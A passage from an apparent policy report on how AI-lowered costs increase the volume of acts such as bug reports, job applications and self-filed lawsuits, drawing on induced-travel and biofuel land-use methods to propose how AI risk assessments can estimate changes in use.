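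American figures rose even more sharply. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs a tip line for the public and technology companies, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which was scanning images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. Stanford CIS explains that the scans looked for matches with known material showing real victims. Amazon's reports were therefore not evidence that anyone had made new images with AI.

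Most of Amazon's matches were also wrong. Amazon later had people review the 1,098,047 reports from these scans and judged 99.6 per cent to be false positives, which leaves about 4,400 reports.

Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, or six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times. That total still includes several kinds of report. More than 12,000 concerned material that companies found in training data, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate abuse images, and more than 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed them. The last two groups come closest to measuring use, but NCMEC's yearly totals for 2023 and 2024 don't separate them, so nobody can calculate their growth from these totals.

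### Bug reports to the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to its maintainers. From 2019 the project offered a bounty, a cash reward for real flaws, and reporters earned over $100,000 for finding 87 of them. Then language models made it easy to write a report that looked expert without finding anything.

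In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. More than 15 per cent of reports had once described real security flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. LWN reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He also tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts. The project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026.

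At first the flow dried up. Then it returned at a higher rate and with much better reports. By May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. The share with real flaws had recovered to 15 or 16 per cent, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). For every 100 reports in 2024, these figures imply roughly the following:

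| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 225 | 450 |
| Real security flaws | 15 | Under 11 | 70 |
| Other reports | 85 | Over 214 | 380 |

By the spring of 2026 the maintainers' situation was worse than ever, even though the quality of reports had improved. They had to read several times as many reports as in 2024, and a real flaw takes more work than a false one, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish a warning. The project accepted no security reports in July 2026, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg told his mailing list that about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend in late October and the days after it.

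AI's role in this case is unusually clear. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. Building a working demonstration of a flaw once took skill, but now takes "just a prompt or two".

The bounty's role is less clear. Stenberg suspected that the money had attracted bad reports, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had flat or slightly falling numbers of reports over the same four quarters, even though their reporters had access to the same AI tools. By April 2026, however, maintainers of more than two dozen projects, including Ruby, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend as curl. A year of flat numbers was weak evidence about the next year, which is a reason for caution about the phishing counts too.

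The extra reports also made curl safer. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that would fix 22 flaws, one with a severity rating that the project had given only twice since 2021. Criminals can use the same tools to look for flaws, so a flaw that nobody reports may be used in an attack.

The benefit of each report may be shrinking, though. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI developer Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed security flaws at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts 5 real security flaws, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 reports of things that were not bugs, and 1 whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 described something worth fixing, but most were theoretical problems that no user had run into, and the one flaw Anthropic had rated medium turned out to be minor. curl's maintainers have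 also become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which lowers the confirmed share somewhat.

Since 26 October the curl project has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, so that outsiders can help. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The volume of reports therefore created a small security risk, even if every report was correct.

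### Job applications and the value of a cover letter

An application can do harm without being false or careless. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. They compared the period from January 2021 to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the period from then until July 2024:

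| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to read the job post and apply | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average length of an application | 89 words | 111 words |
| Chance that an application wins the job | 100 (index) | 45 |

The time taken to apply fell by 27 per cent, while applications per job more than doubled. If the shorter time were the only cause, the elasticity of use would be about 2.5, which is implausibly high. The fall in measured time probably understates how much easier applying became, because the measure leaves out applications that took less than four seconds. More people may also have been looking for work. The platform's own AI tool wrote only 14 per cent of the later applications, and Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe how many people used other tools.

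An employer hires at most one person for each of these jobs, so a worker who sends more applications mostly takes chances away from other workers. The greater harm is that employers lose information about applicants. Before ChatGPT, tailoring a letter to the job took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the work. A letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs that paid $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who sent tailored letters, and such letters no longer predicted who would do the job successfully.

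Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid less but got weaker workers. Able workers therefore bore most of the loss.

That simulation is an extreme case that uses data from before ChatGPT to isolate the effect of losing the letters. In the real market, the share of jobs that employers filled fell to 97 per cent of its previous level, and the share of those jobs that workers completed fell to 99 per cent of its previous level. The total loss in the simulation was also only about 1 per cent. The harm is therefore mostly unfairness between workers, which the overall figures would not show.

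A test comparing one AI-written letter with one human-written letter would have missed this. The AI letter might well be better, and the first applicants to use AI would gain. The letters lose their value only once most applicants use AI, so the harm from each AI-written application depends on how many others there are.

Larger job sites also report growth, but with less evidence about its cause. Fortune (2025) cites a New York Times report that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45 per cent in a year, to 11,000 a minute in June 2025. *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025) quotes a company representative who gave the same percentage but a rate of only about 9,500 a minute. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of a harder job market.

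### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

Anyone may sue in a US federal court without a lawyer, but few people used to manage it. They had to find the right law, set out their facts in the form a court requires and follow complicated procedures. A chatbot can now help with all of this for almost nothing, though the court still charges a $405 filing fee.

Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) counted federal cases filed by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners. These averaged about 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 79 per cent above the 2005 to 2022 average. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of 2.8 million filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.3 to 16.9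 per cent, and that the rise persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

The number of lawsuits filed with lawyers did not fall, so most of the extra cases filed without them were probably new ones. The growth was concentrated in areas where a well-written complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit. AI also made drafting easier in areas such as patents, but the main obstacle there had always been the need for experts and long disputes over evidence, and the share of people without lawyers hardly changed.

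Vermont is an extreme example. The Decoder reports that filings there by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in 2024, most of them from immigrants who wanted a court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. Online guides suggested drafting the complaint with Microsoft's Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it and filing in Vermont because its court was fast. The total cost was $555, including the court's fee. Vermont accounts for about an eighth of the national increase up to 2024, so part of the growth came from people sharing a method that worked.

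Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. They ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and, according to The Decoder, it flagged 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. If the 2025 share applied to all 41,490 cases, AI wrote part of about 4,400 complaints, while the increase over the old average was about 18,300. Those complaints would account for only about a quarter of the growth, even if nobody would have filed them without AI. But the detector may miss text that people have edited, and it can't identify complaints that people wrote themselves after asking a chatbot for advice.

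Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain the rise equally well. Filings began to climb in 2021, household debts have grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. This fits poorly with Shah and Levy's finding that the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Nearly all of the growth came from people who chose to sue. The response makes a stronger point about 2025, when federal agencies dropped many of their own cases against companies and may have left individuals to bring them, but that can't explain the growth in 2024. AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase, but the evidence doesn't support a precise share.

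The burden on courts grew faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, each case brought by someone without a lawyer produced an average of 23.3 entries in the court's records in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. These entries include requests from either side and orders from the judge. Together with the growth in cases, this raised the total number of such entries per court by 158 per cent. Only Congress can add permanent federal judges, so the extra work probably leaves less time for other cases, although cases are not yet taking longer.

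Some of the new plaintiffs have good claims that they could never have afforded to bring before, though it is uncertain how many do. Georgetown Law's response notes that people without lawyers now lose somewhat less often and settle somewhat more. But Levy told MLex that they still very rarely win, and other research suggests that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often. Counting court wins also misses some of the benefit, since an immigrant who has waited years for a decision gains if the lawsuit merely prompts the agency to act.

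### Refusals of care and the cost of tracking people

Companies and governments can also do more of something once it takes less staff time. Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide government-funded health cover mainly to older Americans, often require approval before they pay for treatment. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing suggests a link with automation but doesn't prove one, because the company could have tightened its criteria anyway.

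Doctors decide how many requests to send, so the number of reviews can't grow as freely as in the example of the benefits agency, but it did grow. The health research group KFF counted 3.4 million refusals by all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2022 and 4.1 million in 2024, although the share of requests refused rose only from 7.4 to 7.7 per cent. Much of the increase in refusals came from more requests and more people with such plans.

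Patients appeal only about one in nine of their insurers' refusals, even though they win more than four fifths of those appeals, so appeals do little to restrain an insurer that refuses too often. Automation makes refusing cheaper for the insurer but leaves the work of appealing to someone who is ill. In January 2026 the US government began testing AI-aided approval in traditional Medicare in six states. It pays the companies that run the reviews a share of the money saved, which could encourage refusals even more than cheaper reviews do.

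Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani made the general argument about cost early on, in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014). They estimated that secretly following a suspect with five cars costs the police $275 an hour. Because nearly all of the expense of a GPS tracker is in fitting it, its hourly cost falls from about $10 over one day to 36 cents over 28 days, roughly 1/760 of the cost of using the cars. They suggested that courts should treat a new method as a violation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, since expense had always protected most people from being followed.

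They estimated prices and did not count how many more people the police tracked. Even if the price elasticity of demand for tracking were only 0.3, the lower price would imply about seven times as much tracking, and tracking someone by GPS is no less intrusive than following them by car. Fear of a legal challenge or the need for a warrant could keep the increase well below that. Their argument also applies to work that AI makes cheaper but GPS did not, such as watching camera footage and reading messages, where most of the cost was paying for people's time.

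### What still limited each act

The size of the fall in cost is a poor guide to which of these acts grew. The remaining costs, and who bears them, explain more:

| Act | Change in number | Main remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | No clear rise | Web addresses and ways to get the money |
| Complex lawsuits without a lawyer | Hardly any | Experts, evidence and time |
| Simpler lawsuits without a lawyer | Large rise | A $405 fee and a reason to sue |
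| Job applications on Freelancer.com | 2.2 times as many per job | Almost nothing for the applicant |
| Security reports to curl | 4 to 5 times as many in two years | Almost nothing for the reporter |

The last two acts take the sender almost no effort and leave most of the work to the recipient. A shortage of jobs or maintainers doesn't stop people from sending more. It can even encourage them, because a worker whose chance per application has halved needs to send twice as many applications for the same chance of a job.

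Recipients can restore some barriers to submission, if the law allows it. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to new stories after submissions rose fivefold. Federal courts can't turn everyone away like this. Stenberg considered a fee for bug reports to curl, which would deter careless senders, but rejected it partly because it would also keep out some people who had found real flaws. The trade-off is harder in court, where a higher fee would exclude the people whom cheap drafting helped most.

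## Methods from transport planning and life-cycle analysis that estimate changes in use

The counts of lawsuits, job applications and bug reports measure growth after it happened. Transport planners often have to estimate such growth in advance, because a highway is hard to remove once it is built. Environmental analysts have the same problem with biofuels, because farmers may clear land to grow the crops. Both fields once assumed that use would stay the same, but now have methods for estimating how it changes.

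### From delay to miles driven in California

For decades, environmental reviews in California judged a project's effect on transport by "level of service", a grade for how freely cars can move. If new housing would slow traffic, the developer could improve the grade by widening the road. A case study by the U.S. Department of Transportation describes projects that narrowed sidewalks to make room for cars. Many people thought these measures made the environmental damage worse, because wider roads attract more driving.

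A 2013 state law, SB 743, led California to change the measure. Since July 2020, agencies have had to estimate vehicle miles travelled, the distance people drive because of a project, according to *AB 2059* (2026), the California State Assembly's analysis of a later bill. *SB 743 at 10*, by the state's transport department, Caltrans, explains that reviews of highway projects now look at the traffic a project would induce instead of the speed of cars. A highway widening that would have passed easily under the old measure can therefore now count as harmful.

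### The induced travel calculator

To estimate the extra driving, agencies can use an online calculator from a research centre at the University of California, Davis. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Background on Induced Travel* gives the formula:

induced miles = (added lane-miles / existing lane-miles) × existing miles driven × elasticity

The method assumes that a 1 per cent increase in lane-miles (a lane-mile is one mile of a single lane) increases driving by 1 per cent on interstate highways and by 0.75 per cent on other freeways, expressways and main roads. These elasticities, which measure the response to road length rather than to cost, come mainly from Duranton and Turner's study of American cities and later work with similar methods. The method estimates the extra driving per year, 3 to 10 years after the road opens, with a margin of error of roughly 20 per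 cent either way.

*Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville 2024) gives the example of adding 20 lane-miles of freeway in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, east of Los Angeles. The calculator estimates that this would add 100.9 million miles of driving a year, with a range of about 81 to 121 million, whereas an assessment that held driving fixed would estimate no increase. The estimate uses an elasticity of 1, which means that each new lane eventually becomes as busy as the average existing one, at about 13,800 vehicles a day, or 5 million miles per lane-mile a year.

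The calculator's data now run to 2024, according to the National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The centre left out 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic had reduced driving. Caltrans' *Data Updates in the NCST California Induced Travel Calculator 2022-2024* requires agencies with unfinished analyses to use the latest year. The traffic data are easy to update, but the elasticities still come from past roads, so the Lucas critique applies to them. Manville says that widening existing roads, now more common than building new ones, might produce a different elasticity. Better internet access might also make drivers less responsive to new roads, but nobody has tested either idea.

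### What highway agencies object to

A developer or agency whose project adds driving is supposed to offset it, for example by paying for buses, cycle lanes or housing near public transport. Offsetting 100 million miles of driving a year is expensive. LA Metro, the transport authority for Los Angeles County, has called the requirement "an unfunded mandate".

Some critics say that one elasticity can't be right for every road. Manville accepts that roads will differ from the average but thinks this alone doesn't justify abandoning it, just as doctors don't abandon a vaccine because it protects some people less. In 2023 he led a panel of academics and transport professionals for the Southern California Association of Governments, a regional planning body that wanted to build many toll lanes. Most of the academics accepted the elasticity of 1, and most of the professionals doubted it. Manville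 sided with the academics on ordinary lanes, even though the association paid for his report.

The main alternative is a travel demand model, a computer simulation of where people in a region go and how they get there. It can account for local conditions, but it tends to underestimate induced travel because it handles feedback poorly. For instance, if a faster road leads people to move further from work, a model that assumes people stay in the same homes will leave out their longer commutes. An expert review published by Caltrans (2020) found weaknesses in both methods and large differences in quality between models. Volker and Handy (2025) wrote in *Review of LA Metro's Proposed Induced VMT Estimation Methods* that practically no model in use in California could pass the state's test for estimating induced travel from a single project.

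Toll lanes are harder to assess because extra space encourages driving while a toll discourages it, and there is hardly any evidence on which effect is larger. If solo drivers can pay to enter a carpool lane, the calculator treats it like an ordinary lane, but the calculator isn't meant for lanes where everyone pays.

Rural agencies make the most detailed case against the calculator. The California Rural Counties Task Force's *Rural Induced Demand Study* (2025) argues that new lanes save little time on empty roads and so can't attract much traffic. It compared the calculator's predictions with measured traffic for 15 past projects and found that the predictions were consistently too high, especially for large projects. It also points out that the calculator's makers considered three ways to validate the tool but used none, because the data were missing or too poor.

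The task force added the calculator's estimate to the traffic growth it expected from population, then compared the total with actual traffic. This weakens the comparison, because if people drove less after a county lost jobs, the shortfall would be counted as the calculator's error. Volker and Handy (2025), in *Review of the Rural Induced Demand Study*, reply that the evidence shows induced travel in rural areas too. Even without congestion, a wider road can be faster or feel safer. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Volker and Handy help run the calculator and the task force represents agencies that want to build roads. The complaint about validation is still fair, although induced travel can't be observed directly, so any other method would have the same problem.

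The task force wants agencies to skip the analysis of induced travel unless a project relieves regular congestion, could save drivers at least 15 minutes and opens up land that developers could use. Few projects would meet all three conditions. For the rest, agencies would again estimate zero induced travel, including for roads that save thousands of people ten minutes a day.

Another objection, made by people on both sides of Manville's panel, is that miles driven are not a harm in themselves. The calculator predicts the number of uses (here, miles driven), which an assessor still has to multiply by the harm per mile to get total harm. If the average vehicle emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, the Riverside lanes would add about 40,000 tonnes a year. If half of the driving were electric, the calculator would predict the same number of miles, but the lanes would add about 20,000 tonnes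 from exhausts.

### How much the new rules changed

An accurate forecast doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. California's environmental review law sets no fixed amount of mitigation, according to the Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *CEQA VMT Mitigation FAQ* (2026). An agency can approve a project despite its environmental effects if it states its reasons, such as a need for jobs. The first major project under the rules went ahead with measures that would offset less than half of its additional driving, according to *CA Will Continue to Undermine Its Climate Goals by Widening Highways* (2024), a Streetsblog California article by opponents of highway expansion.

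In *Mitigating VMT from Highway Expansion Projects*, Lee, Volker and Handy (2026) found only six highway expansions that had begun environmental review since Caltrans adopted its guidance in 2020. The guidance may have discouraged others, but a lack of money or a change in state priorities could also explain the low number.

The legislature has since exempted some roads through AB 2059, which became law on 27 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2059*, 2026). Reviews must now presume that a transport project has no significant effect on driving if at least 70 per cent of it lies in certain rural counties (Del Norte Triplicate, *Board of Supervisors Have No Questions Regarding AB 2059*, 2026). Projects that add ordinary lanes to state highways qualify only if they meet a proven need for safety or evacuation. Rural agencies had argued that their residents have no alternative to driving and that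 wildfires make escape routes essential.

These are good reasons to build a road, but they are not evidence that it won't add traffic. In *CEQA Reform Bill Will Get Final Assembly Hearing on Wednesday*, the environmental planner Noonan (2026) expected the bill to allow roads that the existing rules would have stopped. The effect may be small, because few large highway expansions were expected in these counties, according to the Assembly's analysis. An earlier version of the bill, which covered rural counties, capped the cost of offsetting traffic at 5 per cent of a project's budget. The Orange County Business Council (2026) asked legislators to extend that version to the whole state, and dropped its support when they narrowed the bill instead.

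### Attributional and consequential analysis

Life-cycle analysis adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. An attributional analysis calculates the share of existing emissions that belongs to the product. A consequential analysis estimates how total emissions would change if people adopted it.

Suppose a new data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year on a grid that emits an average of 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. An attributional analysis uses that average and assigns the data centre 20,000 tonnes a year. But if the grid's wind farms and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, gas plants will have to supply the additional power. If they emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the data centre adds 40,000 tonnes a year. Both figures can be correct, but only the second is useful for deciding whether to build the data centre.

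If analysts apply attributional analysis consistently, the footprints of all products add up to total emissions. The method also relies mostly on records of what has already happened, whereas a consequential analysis needs a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can check directly. The attributional method is therefore the sensible choice for a company reporting last year's emissions, but it is a mistake to use its result to predict the effect of a policy that will change the market.

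### Biofuels and land on other continents

American support for ethanol made from maize relied partly on this mistake. Burning ethanol releases carbon that the maize took from the air, so analysts gave the fuel a credit for that carbon. After including emissions from farming and processing, they estimated that ethanol produced about 74 grams of greenhouse gases per megajoule of energy, against 92 for petrol, or 20 per cent less.

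If the United States turns more of its maize harvest into fuel, less is left for people and animals to eat. Grain becomes more expensive, and farmers elsewhere clear forest and grassland to grow more, which releases carbon from the trees and soil. This is called indirect land-use change. Searchinger and colleagues (2008), in a paper in *Science*, used a model of world agriculture to estimate how much land farmers would clear, then spread the emissions over 30 years of ethanol production. This added 104 grams per megajoule to ethanol's emissions, making them nearly double those of petrol.

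The first calculation left a gap of 18 grams between ethanol and petrol, so ethanol is worse if indirect land-use change adds more than that. Later estimates were much lower than 104, partly because newer models assumed that farmers would get more from existing fields and clear less land:

| Estimate for maize ethanol | Grams per megajoule | Above 18? |
|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | Yes |
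| California's regulator, 2009 | 30 | Yes |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | Yes |
| California's regulator, 2015 | About 20 | Barely |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | About 4 | No |

The comparison with 18 grams is rough, because ethanol plants have become more efficient since 2008, which raises the break-even figure. But recent estimates are not all low. Lark and colleagues (2022) examined what American farmers actually planted after the government required more biofuel, and concluded that maize ethanol was probably at least 24 per cent worse for the climate than petrol. Other researchers dispute how much of the new cropland was due to ethanol.

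Regulators still had to choose a number. California added its estimate of land-use emissions to each fuel's official total, so lowering the estimate for ethanol from 30 to 20 grams made ethanol more valuable under the state's rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency also counted land-use change in 2010, and found that ethanol from new, efficient plants would cut emissions by 21 per cent, just over the 20 per cent the law required. The European Union published estimates in 2015 for suppliers to report, but did not count them when deciding whether a fuel met its emissions standard. Instead, it limited the use of fuels from food crops, which did not require an exact figure.

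A consequential analysis includes only the changes its author thinks to model. The ethanol analyses give emissions per megajoule and mostly assume that each megajoule of ethanol replaces one of petrol. If more ethanol makes fuel cheaper, people will drive more, and some of the ethanol will add to petrol use instead of replacing it.

### Rebound in the standard for digital technology

Digital companies often claim that their products reduce other people's emissions, for instance because a video call replaces a flight. Multiplying the saving from one such call by the total number of calls overstates the reduction, because many people call when they would never have travelled.

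In 2022 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, issued L.1480, a standard for assessing how digital products affect greenhouse gas emissions. Under the standard, assessors compare the world with the product to a reference scenario without it. They count the emissions from the equipment itself, the savings or increases that come directly from its use, and "higher-order effects", which include rebound. If they lack the data to quantify rebound, they should at least identify and describe it.

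Describing rebound is much better than ignoring it, but a description can't be subtracted from a saving. A company could report a precise saving of 10,000 tonnes alongside a paragraph saying that people may travel more, and readers would probably remember the 10,000 tonnes. The standard is also voluntary, and there is little public evidence of how many assessors follow it in full.

Lack of data is a real obstacle to estimating changes in use, but also a convenient excuse for not trying. Blackhurst (2024), in *Energy Use for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that existing US government surveys are slow and don't follow the same people over time. Among other questions, he asks how much more people would travel if self-driving cars let them do something else on the way. He recommends using several scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, as energy planners already do when they can't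 predict prices or policy.

### Growth-inducing effects in American law

American law has recognised the problem since the 1970s. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under regulations from 1978, these included "growth inducing effects", such as new housing or industry that a road makes possible. California's environmental law has a similar requirement.

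A dispute over an airport in Hillsboro, Oregon, closely resembles the case of the benefits agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved a new runway, assuming that the number of flights would be the same with or without it. In 2011, in *Barnes v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA had to consider whether greater capacity would attract more flights. The FAA then estimated the additional flights and found that their effects would not be significant. The court accepted this finding in 2017, so the runway was not blocked.

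That duty is now weaker because in February 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality moved to withdraw the national regulations, including the definition that mentioned growth, and left agencies to write their own procedures. The Act still covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but agencies no longer have a common rule that defines these effects to include growth.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the reviews further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency that approved it for not fully studying the additional drilling the railway would encourage, or the refining of the oil elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and that judges should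 defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how far to look.

A practical argument for this limit is that the agency had no power over oil wells or refineries, and a review of every consequence could take years and still be wrong. But the railway made commercial sense only if it carried a lot of oil, so additional drilling was one of the easier effects to foresee.

The decision doesn't clearly excuse an agency from counting additional use of the project itself. More flights on a new runway are not a separate project in the way that an oil well is separate from a railway. Even so, an agency that assumes no growth can probably defend that choice in court more easily than it could have in 2011.

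### When a disputed estimate is better than zero

A positive estimate is closer to the true effect than zero is whenever the true effect is more than half the estimate. For interstates, the calculator's elasticity of 1 is therefore better than zero if the true elasticity is above 0.5. The recent studies that the National Center for Sustainable Transportation cites found elasticities from about 0.77 to 1.34, so 1 is clearly better than zero for most urban highways. This is less certain for a remote road with no congestion.

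Searchinger and colleagues' estimate of 104 grams may well fail the test, since most later estimates are below 52. But replacing it with zero in 2008 would have been a mistake, because several of the lower estimates also put ethanol's emissions above petrol's. To decide whether a product does more harm than the one it replaces, an assessor needs to know which side of the break-even point the effect falls on, and an inaccurate estimate can still show this correctly.

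However, people have a reason to fight over a number once it determines who gets money or permission. In 2025 Congress ordered the government to exclude indirect land-use change from the calculation of a clean-fuel tax credit, a change that benefits ethanol producers. California's presumption for rural roads has much the same effect, and neither law required evidence that the true figure was zero.

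More complicated methods are subject to the same pressure. Manville warns that analysts can adjust a travel model's results after running it, in ways that outsiders may not be able to trace. The calculator is cruder, but its formula and data are public, so a highway agency that wants a lower estimate has to argue openly for a different elasticity.

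## How an AI assessment can include changes in use

California's planners can apply a measured elasticity to almost any new highway. AI assessors have no comparable figure, but some researchers have begun to estimate how many more harmful acts AI will lead to. The closest work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

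Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The result is the expected damage in dollars per year. The first two factors give the volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

Suppose 1,000 attackers make 10 attempts each without AI, and 1,500 attackers make 12 each with it. Total attempts rise from 10,000 to 18,000, a volume uplift of 1.8. If each attempt's chance of success also rises from 5 to 6 per cent, expected damage more than doubles. An assessor who measured only the chance of success would report a 20 per cent increase.

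### How many attacks AI might add

SaferAI's researchers first estimated each factor without AI, mostly using data from before criminals widely used it. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the same factors for attackers whose AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. This took so much time that the experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts.

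With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Volume uplift was largest for amateur phishing and for data breaches by criminals who buy stolen passwords. None of the four factors was the largest contributor to the increase in every scenario, but attempts per attacker was never the largest. The language model's explanations included the greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure, which AI may not remove. If that is right, tracking today's attackers more closely would be a poor way to forecast growth, because it would miss new attackers.

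The estimates of volume are much less certain than the estimates of success. Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no such limit. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The volume uplift in the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

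The language model also introduced an error. Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the model often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline data. This removed rare high values and lowered the average.

The large estimated uplift for phishing doesn't fit the Anti-Phishing Working Group's counts, which showed no clear rise. Either the counts missed many attacks or the estimate is too high. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. They also assume that attackers get past any safeguards on the AI, and they leave out how defenders would respond.

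In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to an AI as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. The increase would be $43.1 billion if defenders' AI prevented half of the additional damage from common attacks such as phishing, and $30.7 billion if it prevented three quarters. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, so the range is more useful than any single figure.

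Their model expresses the additional attacks as a fraction of existing ones. They point out that the resulting estimate may be too low once AI can carry out attacks by itself, because the number of attacks would then depend less on how many people are available to attack.

### Energy models in which AI demand depends on cost

In some energy models, demand for AI already depends on its price. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to GCAM, a model of energy supply and demand, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. They multiplied the amount of computing by the electricity each computation needs to get AI's total electricity use, a calculation with the same form as the one for total harm. The amount of computing depends on its price and on national income. In their main scenario, AI data centres use about 830 terawatt-hours in 2050,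 roughly a tenth of all American electricity.

In the version of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) submitted to a workshop, varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. The income elasticity (the percentage rise in demand when income grows by one per cent) had a much larger effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.5 increased electricity use in mid-century by about 150 per cent, and lowering it to 1.6 cut use by 56 per cent.

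Kim and colleagues conclude that AI demand responds weakly to price, but this can't be inferred from their model because they assumed the elasticities, basing them partly on studies of internet services and Bitcoin. They also kept the electricity per computation fixed in these runs, so the price of computing probably changed too little for any elasticity to have much effect. If the price fell tenfold, however, an elasticity of 0.2 would raise use 1.6-fold and an elasticity of 1.2 would raise it 16-fold.

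### A procedure for assessors

Most assessors don't need a model of the whole economy or of all cybercrime. They can include changes in use in eight steps:

1. Name the act and its full cost to the person or organisation that orders it, with and without the AI system.
2. Measure the harm per use in both cases.
3. Calculate the break-even elasticity.
4. Estimate how strongly use will respond to the lower cost.
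5. Adjust for acts that the new uses replace, and for new users or new kinds of case.
6. Report total harm as a range.
7. State the number of uses at which the conclusion would change.
8. Count uses after release, and reassess as they approach that number.

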